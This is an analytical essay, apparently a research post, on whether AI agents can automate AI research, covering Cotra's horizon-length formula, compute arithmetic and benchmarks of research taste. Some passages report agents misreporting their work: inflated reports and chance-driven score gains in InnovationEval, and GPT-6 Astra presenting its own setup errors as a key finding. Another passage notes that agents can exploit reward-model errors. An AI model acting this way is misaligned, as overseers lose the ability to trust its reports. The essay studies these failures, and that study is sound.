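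In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices. The agents' daily running time averaged 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher, up from 3.1 in mid-August. Running time doesn't measure how useful the output was. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing supply had also grown a lot since 2025.

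OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount, or 30 percent of its computing power. If a team that is 40 percent smaller does as much with agents as the full team does without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is well below the tenfold speed-up that Cotra suspects in AI research. The estimate is only a rough check, because people may be cautious when answering a hypothetical question about losing colleagues. Respondents were willing to give up a smaller share of computing power than of headcount, which suggests that they considered computing power harder to spare.

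In interviews with OpenAI, researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop" (careless machine-made work). They said people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's Codex agent helped produce key insights for pretraining that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Agents at the best-equipped laboratories may therefore already contribute more to discovery than InnovationEval's result suggests, though the interviews don't show how much of that contribution came from the agents themselves.

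### Why agents succeed at some tasks and fail at others

The amount of compute each attempt takes explains part of the difference. InnovationEval's 3,000 GPU-hours would be enough for 36,000 of autoresearch's five-minute runs, but only 37 post-training runs that each occupied eight chips for ten hours. Testing a single idea for a gain of one standard deviation would use 32 of those 37 runs, 16 for the new method and 16 for the baseline. With so few runs, an agent has to decide which ideas to test and how far to trust a single result, because it can't try many changes and keep whatever scores best.

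Large improvements are also easier to detect. One measurement is enough to show that a rewrite makes a program several times faster, and a method that recovers nearly all of the gap between two models is easy to tell from one that recovers a quarter. In InnovationEval, chance variation was large enough to make a useless method look like an improvement, so the agents could raise their scores without learning anything.

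Fable 5.1's failure with SDPO shows the opposite risk. It dropped the method after getting bad results, even though the method had worked for its inventors. The SmolLM3 team may have made the same mistake with Muon. An agent that can do only a few runs is unlikely to discover such an error.

Quick, clear measurements are not always enough. OpenAI's agents had a success rate of only 25 percent on code that serves models to users, even though that code runs quickly and its speed is easy to measure. Anthropic's speed test comes with a complete set of correctness checks, whereas production code has to fit into a large existing system and meet requirements that may not be covered by any test. This probably makes it harder for an agent to know when it has finished, but OpenAI's figures don't show whether this is the reason for the low success rate.

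Debugging often gives clearer feedback. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when it would normally have taken two to three days. Each test showed whether the job still crashed, so Claude had feedback to work from even without a ready-made score to improve.

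## Feedback delay in hours and horizon length in tokens

An agent waiting two days for a training run can switch off or do other work. The wait slows the research, but in Cotra's forecast the compute needed to train an AI depends on how much the AI processes, so the estimate shouldn't count hours spent waiting.

### Cotra's formula

Cotra measures effective horizon length, the average amount of data a model must process to tell with a given confidence whether a small change to it helped or hurt, in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the processing a model does in one second when it runs at human speed. On fast hardware, a subjective year can pass in hours. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, equates the 300 billion tokens in GPT-3's training with about 3,000 years of human reading, or roughly three tokens per subjective second. (TAI stands for transformative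 AI.) The training compute is then

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the model's FLOP per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of samples the model needs, each one horizon long. If everything else stays the same, a horizon a thousand times as long takes a thousand times as much compute.

Cotra's example is a model that learns new video games as quickly as a person does. It has 3 billion parameters, uses 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and needs an hour of play per sample. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, training takes 65 billion samples and about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which Cotra estimated would cost about $200 million. With a horizon of one second, the same model would need 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

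For a transformative model, Cotra assumed about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, and considered three ranges for H:

| Case | Range of H, in subjective time | Median H | Median training FLOP with 2020 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ |

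The report gives 8.8 hours as the lower end of the long range, but this must be an error. Each range spans a factor of 1,000, so a range with a median of one year must start at 1.7 weeks. The compute medians differ by a factor of more than 1,000 because they come from wide probability distributions for all the inputs, not from multiplying the central values.

Cotra called H the largest source of uncertainty in this part of the forecast. The argument for a long H is that a transformative model may need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Natural selection produced that ability over generations that each lasted months or years, so training a model to have it might take feedback over similar periods.

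### Hours, tokens and human working time

METR's task time horizon is easy to confuse with Cotra's measure. METR's horizon describes how much serial human labour an AI can replace, not how long the AI can work alone (METR, 2026). AI systems usually finish the tasks they solve much faster than people do.

The measure is also imprecise and depends on the kind of work. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* argues that time is a poor measure of difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it doesn't follow that Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard.

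An experiment can have a long feedback delay in hours but a short horizon in tokens. Suppose an agent reads some earlier results, chooses an experiment and writes the code. The experiment runs for 48 hours on eight H100s, and then the agent reads the result. The agent has read and written a total of 20,000 tokens.

| Quantity | What it measures | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Turnaround time | Clock time from decision to result | 48 hours |
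| Processing before the result | Text the agent reads and writes | 20,000 tokens, or just under 2 subjective hours |
| Task time horizon | Human working time of tasks the AI completes half the time | Not determined by this experiment |

Entering 48 hours as H would overestimate the agent's processing about 26-fold. Cotra anticipated such cases, noting that an agent may need to act only at the start of a long episode, long before anyone can score the outcome.

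Cotra also expected that running the agent's environment would take much less compute than running the agent. In machine learning research the opposite is often true, because the environment is itself a training run. At the usual speed, the 48-hour experiment takes about 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. An agent with 100 billion active parameters needs about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to process its 20,000 tokens and then train on them, some 35,000 times less than the experiment.

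Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, include this cost in a simple formula:

total cost ∝ (N + Nₑ) × E

N is the size of the agent's model, E is the number of interactions, and Nₑ is the size of a model that would take as much compute to run as the environment. When Nₑ is much larger than N, as it is here, nearly all the compute goes to the environment. A million 48-hour experiments would take 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than five times the level that most 2026 Claude models stayed below. The agent's share would be 1.6 × 10²² FLOP. With five-minute runs on one chip, the million experiments would take about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

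The delay also limits how often the agent can learn. Unless it learns from choices its older versions made, each parameter update has to wait 48 hours for new results. That allows only about 180 updates a year, however many experiments run in parallel.

### What lengthens the effective horizon

The 20,000 tokens are only what the agent processes for one result. The effective horizon is longer if it takes more than one result to show whether a change to the agent improved its choices.

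One reason is chance, since confirming a small gain may take nine runs of each method. The agent can start all of them with one command and read a summary, which uses many more chips but few extra tokens. If the agent gets only one noisy run per choice, training has to average over more choices instead. With nine times as many choices, the 20,000 tokens become 180,000.

Horizons also lengthen when many decisions share one score. Suppose a project consists of 200 such experiments, and the agent is scored only on the final model. The agent then processes 4 million tokens before it gets a score. That is about 15 subjective days, which is in Cotra's long range. The score also combines the effect of each decision with the effects of 199 others. If all 200 matter equally and independently, the agent needs about 200 times as many decisions to learn the same lesson as it would if each were scored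 separately.

Hilton and colleagues tested this effect in a deliberately simple setting. A small network labelled handwritten digits and received a reward immediately after each correct answer. The training algorithm, however, also credited each reward to earlier answers, which had nothing to do with it. By changing how far back this credit reached, the researchers could vary the horizon h from 1 to 256 steps without changing the task. They derived that the variance of the updates is approximately

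Σ + Π × (h + 1/h − 2)

Σ is the noise from the task itself, and Π is the strength of the noise from misplaced credit. At h = 1 the second term is zero. At large h it grows almost in proportion to h, and so does the number of samples needed to average it out.

The number of samples needed to reach 99 percent accuracy followed this pattern closely, although the fit was worse for short horizons and large models. A longer horizon therefore requires fewer samples than Cotra's multiplication suggests, as long as the fixed part dominates. If the number of samples is proportional to 10 + h, for example, raising h from 1 to 100 multiplies it by 10 instead of 100. But the experiment leaves out the long exploration an agent may need before it succeeds even once at a long task.

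Some outcomes appear only in frontier runs. A developer makes too few of these runs to average out luck, and each one reflects hundreds of earlier choices. The agent can't get more frontier runs to learn from by doing more processing.

### What shortens it

Useful feedback often arrives before the final result. An agent can learn within minutes that its code crashes, and the early loss curve can show that a learning rate is too high. These signals also let the agent distinguish the effects of individual decisions.

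Developers can also train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would judge an action or how a project would turn out. Cotra compares this to adults praising a child for brushing their teeth, where the benefit comes years later but the praise is immediate. If predicting a good outcome is easier than producing one, a fairly small number of slow results can train a reward model that scores a very large number of choices. But an agent trained on these scores can learn to exploit their errors.

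Long tasks may also consist mostly of short skills. Cotra gives the example of a hard-to-control body that must keep moving left for 10,000 steps to earn a reward. Learning to move takes many lessons with quick feedback, while learning which way to go takes only a few with slow feedback. If 99.9 percent of lessons take one step and the rest take 10,000, the average lesson takes only 11 steps. OpenAI's Dota 2 program had a horizon of about two minutes in a game that takes about 20, but it beat strong players because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

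The average horizon depends heavily on how much long experience a model needs. In one of Cotra's calculations, a share q of the training data goes to one-second lessons, the same share of the remainder to ten-second lessons, and so on up to a billion seconds. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if q = 0.8 and 4.4 years if q = 0.2.

Pretraining should reduce how much a language model needs to learn from delayed feedback. The model learns programming and much of the published knowledge about machine learning from next-token prediction, which gives feedback at every token, and can then use that knowledge in a 48-hour experiment. It only has to learn from slow results what it didn't learn from text, which probably includes much of research taste.

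### Objections to the concept

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, argues that forecasters can't measure the horizon of a real task well enough to use it. They could fit scaling laws to the task, but even leading laboratories have got such fits wrong. They could also estimate the horizon from the task's feedback loops, which would probably give too high a figure. For example, running a company has feedback loops of months or years, but people learn much of how to do it from quicker ones. The researcher tentatively advises keeping a broad range of horizons and leaning towards the shorter ones.

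The same post notes that the horizon depends on the training method as well as the task. Transfer from other tasks, or a curriculum that starts with easy versions, can replace most of the long-horizon data. A forecaster could instead assign a separate horizon to each stage of training, with one token for pretraining and longer horizons for later stages, but the researcher hadn't tested this. The horizon may also change as a model improves. Hilton and colleagues suggest that it grows once an agent has mastered the skills with quick feedback, and *Elastic Horizon* (2026) argues that the number of steps allowed in training should depend on the agent's current ability.

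Measurements support part of the framework. Hilton and colleagues found that a model of the same size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digit task with the shortest horizon, although compute grew with model size at a similar rate in both. This suggests that tasks can differ by a large constant factor, which is an assumption of the formula, but it doesn't show that the horizon accounts for the whole difference.

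Current language models show that training for long tasks can consist mostly of examples with quick feedback, but not that it can do without examples where feedback takes longer. Most of their training data gives feedback at the next token, yet Claude Mythos Preview has a task time horizon of at least 16 hours. In 2020, Cotra had seen no strong demonstration of a model learning something that would take a person several minutes to learn. But developers also use reinforcement learning on complete tasks, and AI Futures Project reports METR's suggestion that this training could explain the faster growth in time horizons since 2024.

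Longer tasks should still make this later stage take more compute, because a model has to finish a task before anyone can grade it. The software engineer Sean Goedecke discusses the puzzle that METR's trend has sped up despite this. Toby Ord quantifies the problem in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. At the limit of a model's ability, one attempt can take more than a million tokens and end in a single pass or fail. That provides less than one bit of information per million tokens, so Ord estimates that reinforcement learning yields about a millionth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

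The comparison's arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't predict how much a model improves. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes first accepting Ord's reasoning and then being puzzled that reinforcement learning kept working. One plausible explanation is that a pretrained model can already carry out most of the steps, so it needs only a few bits to learn to use them in the right order. An agent that had to learn everything from final results would lack this advantage.

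*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds that OpenAI's research and development compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. This is consistent with tasks twice as long taking twice the compute, but it doesn't establish how much compute a longer effective horizon requires. Over the same period, OpenAI also used the compute for larger models and more experiments, and training methods improved.

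### How the parameter looks in 2026

In the retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander judges that all three of Cotra's cases were probably wrong by at least a factor of ten. He argues that AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds or hours without being generally as capable as people, which rules out a horizon of seconds. He also argues that few human projects need a single mind to plan for years. The AI Futures Project's guess for serious self-improvement is a horizon between these, of a few weeks to a few months.

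This argument treats METR's time horizon as if it were Cotra's effective horizon. A model that completes 16-hour tasks may have learned to do so mainly from short-horizon training, so its success doesn't rule out the short-horizon case and, if anything, makes it more plausible.

Compute can be compared more directly. Cotra's medians assume 2020 methods. If methods have since improved between threefold and sixfold a year, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to between 7 × 10²⁸ and 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 methods. Even the higher figure is half the short-horizon median and about 1/6,000 of the medium-horizon median. If AI systems become transformative within the next year or two, the short-horizon estimate will have been the closest of the three. Otherwise, the medium-horizon estimate remains possible.

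Alexander's other conclusion, that the horizon had little effect on the forecast date, is sounder. Keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would barely have changed the date. Alexander leaves open whether this was due to Cotra's good judgement or luck.

Faster progress has also made horizon length less important. Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold longer horizon delays the date by 5.4 years, compared with 2.9 years at the 10.7-fold growth that Alexander cites for recent years.

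## Whether short-horizon skill is enough to automate AI research

If AI systems can learn to do long tasks mainly from short lessons, they may not need slow practice on months-long projects before they can take over AI research. The argument that they will do so has three premises:

1. Most research decisions get feedback within days.
2. Results from small experiments predict results from large ones well enough.
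3. Progress is mainly an accumulation of such decisions.

If all three are true, an AI that is competent at short tasks can drive research.

Anthropic comes closest to defending the whole argument. It reasons that most progress is incremental and depends on the number and speed of experiments. Since it judges that Claude now does this kind of work well, it concludes that AI can automate much of the work that advances the frontier. This is an experienced developer's judgement about its own product, and Anthropic doesn't measure how much progress came from each kind of work.

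### Decisions that get quick feedback

Researchers get quick feedback on most individual decisions. The SmolLM3 team's standard test took a day and a half, and a bad learning rate often shows up within hours.

Anthropic tested how well Claude makes decisions of this kind, using sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In each session, Anthropic picked a moment when the researcher's choice sent the work off course for a while. Several Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Over 129 such moments, Anthropic's best model of November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, beat the researcher 51 percent of the time, and Claude Mythos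 Preview, in April 2026, did so 64 percent of the time.

The improvement between models is informative because they all faced the same moments. The comparison with people is much less informative, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had made a poor choice. If a researcher and a model each independently pick a good step 80 percent of the time, the model will do better in at least 80 percent of the moments when the researcher picked a bad one, even though they are equally good. Researchers probably make poor choices at difficult moments, when the model is also more likely to go wrong, so the effect is smaller in practice, but it still favours the model.

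Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong. The models' suggestions beat the researcher's step only about 20 percent of the time. If every moment belonged to one of these two groups, a model that won 64 percent of the first and 20 percent of the second would match researchers overall only if they took a detour about two-thirds of the time. Nobody carried out the model's suggestions in either test, so the judge had to guess where they would have led.

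Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) avoided that problem in *TasteVal* by running the experiments. They wrote eight research problems, on topics such as choosing pretraining data and fine-tuning a model. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent implemented every experiment, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem set the standard.

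Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the expert standard (95 percent confidence interval, 1.15 to 4.37). It would typically need about 10 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 23, and it cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. Models received only a validation score, while a hidden test decided the result, so they gained little by repeating a run until it scored well by chance. Since December 2025, the compute efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months. Their final scores, regardless of compute, had doubled only every 14.6 months.

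This is good evidence that models can choose experiments well when feedback is quick. Jaffe and Sherburn say they designed the problems to have short feedback loops and easily checked results. By the usual estimate, the entire budget for an attempt would pretrain one model with about 700 million parameters, so the test couldn't include decisions that depend on larger runs.

### How much errors from small experiments matter

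In *DataDecide*, small runs ranked about four out of five pairs of datasets correctly. That is enough for steady progress if most mistakes are between nearly equal options. An AI that works cheaply can also test an idea in runs of several sizes and repeat doubtful results, as far as the supply of chips allows.

Mistakes that all point the same way are more serious. The scaling rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 led developers to build oversized models for two years. But the experiments that later explained the error were each small, so AI researchers with time to recheck accepted results might have found it sooner. MiniMax's hybrid attention would have been harder to catch because it damaged an ability that the company's small models didn't have. An AI would have needed a larger run to discover that, just as people did. Small experiments therefore seem good enough for most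 decisions, but a few important decisions still have to wait for large runs.

### Whether small steps add up to most progress

A few large decisions can produce most of the gains even if most decisions are small. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the efficiency gains up to 2023 to two changes, the switch to transformers and the corrected balance between model size and data. If that is right, a researcher who could make only incremental improvements would have missed most of those gains.

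A defender of the argument can reply that these ideas were also tested in short experiments. The transformer's growing advantage was visible in small runs, so an AI with only short-horizon skills could have recognised that advantage once somebody had proposed the architecture. It is less clear that such an AI would have proposed it. The NanoGPT speedrun is stronger evidence for the value of incremental work, since simple and moderately difficult changes produced most of its speed-up, but contestants took many of those changes from earlier research.

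*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* takes the opposite view to Anthropic's. It accepts that agents can speed up narrow work, such as making programs more efficient, by repeatedly improving a score that a program can check, but it doubts that this leads to broad self-improvement or explosive progress. Its evidence is a "shadow evaluation", in which an agent tackles the central question of an unpublished conference paper without seeing the findings. According to R&D World, agents running mainly on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, extra GPU credits and web access. The people who wrote the conference paper then graded the agent's work as if they were reviewing it for the conference. The researchers call their conclusions tentative and plan to test more papers and newer models.

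### Decisions with few and late outcomes

The main objection to the argument is that people acquire research taste over a career, and an AI trained on short tasks has no equivalent experience. Research leaders need taste to decide which programme to fund, when to abandon a direction and what to put into a frontier run. The results of these decisions arrive months or years later, and nobody sees what the alternative would have produced.

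But final outcomes are too rare for people to learn much from them either. Suppose that 30 percent of one leader's projects succeed and 20 percent of another's. By the usual statistical standard, it would take about 290 projects by each leader to tell them apart, or 145 years at two projects a year. People with good taste must therefore have learned most of it from something more frequent, such as early results, colleagues' criticism and other people's papers. An AI could learn from these too. Because outcomes are so rare, it is also hard to establish how good anyone's taste is, including that of the experts who provide the standard for AI systems.

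*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses expert opinion as its standard because much AI safety research has no quick test of success. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers reported strong confidence and the scores differed by at least two points. Claude Fable 5, the best model, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60 percent of pairs, while other researchers would have chosen it in an estimated 77 percent.

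The frontier models that Baig and colleagues tested scored from about 41 to 60 percent. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so even Fable 5's result is hard to distinguish from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents.

Part of the weakness may be that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question it was given. Baig and colleagues found some evidence of this in pairs where both proposals answered the same research question. Fable 5 was right about 69 percent of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. If those 74 are part of the 92, as seems likely from the numbers, it was right about only 4 of the other 18, in which both proposals answered the same question.

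Readers on the forum LessWrong objected to *TASTE*'s comparison of models with people. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent for judgements that researchers held with strong confidence after a discussion, and to 77 percent when Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs with a large gap in scores. The models had no such discussion. One reader estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. The team replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. The test also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which projects would succeed.

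*IdeaTaste* (2026) measures how closely AI research proposals match the papers that researchers went on to publish. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature up to 2025, which were compared with 2026 papers from the same four research areas. The models took up much the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. In a blinded review, experts rated the AI proposals furthest below the human papers on expected success. They gave their lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper, which eases the concern that the benchmark penalises good ideas nobody else had thought of.

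When Epoch AI tried to automate its own work, it similarly found that models suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

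Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the organisation's standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that asking a model to review its own research won't fix these problems. The tasks were few and came from one organisation, but the weaknesses resemble those in *IdeaTaste*.

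In both cases, models were better at naming a promising topic than at working out what to do about it. This seems to conflict with *TasteVal*, where Opus 5.5 designed experiments more efficiently than experts. The results probably differ because every problem in *TasteVal* came with a score, so a model could tell whether its last experiment had helped. At Epoch AI, the model had to decide for itself what would count as a finding and whether the measurement had worked.

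### Training taste on short projects

Developers could try to train taste directly, by having a model carry out many short projects and rewarding good results. A hundred thousand projects with *TasteVal*'s full budget would take 4 million H100-hours, or about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is only 6 percent of a 10²⁶-FLOP training run. The model would see more completed projects than any person could in a lifetime. It could learn when to give up on an approach, how far to trust a single noisy run, and how to divide a budget between trying new ideas and checking old ones.

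It is uncertain whether those lessons would help with problems that have no score. In the LessWrong discussion, the *TASTE* team predicted that developers will train models on research with easily checked results, and that models will get much better at it. They didn't know how far this skill would carry over to research that is hard to check. They suspected that models would already be much stronger if gains on one such benchmark transferred well to others. This is only indirect evidence, because developers may not yet have tried hard to train models on such research.

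The startup Inherent is trying to train research taste separately from other abilities. In its system, Faraday, a fairly small language model supervises the research of a much larger one from another company (Import AI, 2026). If this works, developers could train and replace the small model that makes the decisions without retraining the large one that carries them out.

A model could also learn from expert judgements or from records of past projects. Published papers leave out most failures, but large laboratories have records of their own failed experiments. Developers could use such data to train a reward model for decisions whose real outcomes take years. Its judgements would first have to be consistent. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested 14 models on 502 two-choice questions and reports that many change their answers when the two options are swapped. It therefore counts an answer as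 correct only if the model gets it right in both orders, which a model guessing at random would do a quarter of the time.

Developers may have to build taste into models during training, because current models seem to learn little from experience afterwards. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models repeatedly play the complex board game Earthborne Rangers, and reports little evidence that they improve. Human researchers learn from each project, but a model that can't do this starts every project with the judgement it had when training ended, plus whatever notes it can read.

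### If people supplied only the direction

Anthropic argues that research would speed up greatly even if Claude never developed good research taste. It estimates that setting the direction is less than 10% of the work. If people did only that part and Claude did the rest, each person could direct many more projects.

The possible gain depends heavily on how much people have to do besides choosing the direction. Suppose a project used to take a researcher 20 working days, one of them spent choosing the direction. If AI does everything else, the researcher can direct 20 projects in the same time. If the researcher also needs two days to read and check each project's results, they can direct fewer than seven. The inflated reports that agents wrote in InnovationEval suggest that people can't skip the checking yet. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck. Its staff also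 have far more new ideas and projects than the company can pursue, so choosing among them has become more important.

OpenAI's assessment of its own models is more modest than a twentyfold gain. *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform* (ptd, 2026) quotes the company's judgment that, compared with 2024, GPT-6.2 Astra helps about as much as giving every researcher a highly capable engineer as an assistant. That is the minimum for a risk category the model has reached, so the actual effect may be larger.

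More projects also compete for the same chips, which makes it more valuable to choose experiments well. *TastyBench* describes research taste as a multiplier on compute, because a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from each run. It cites the forecast *AI 2027*, which argued that without better selection of experiments, automated research would soon reach "sharply diminishing returns" because of limited hardware and waiting times. People who set only the direction could make some of these choices, but they would have less time for each project, and the AI would make most of the choices about individual experiments.

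Jaffe and Sherburn's results suggest that AI systems can already make many of those choices well. When they put their estimates into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The probability that improvements in taste alone could sustain an accelerating feedback loop rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive substitution. It assumes that the recent trend continues and that skill on problems with a 40-hour computing budget carries over to frontier research, which is the main point in dispute.
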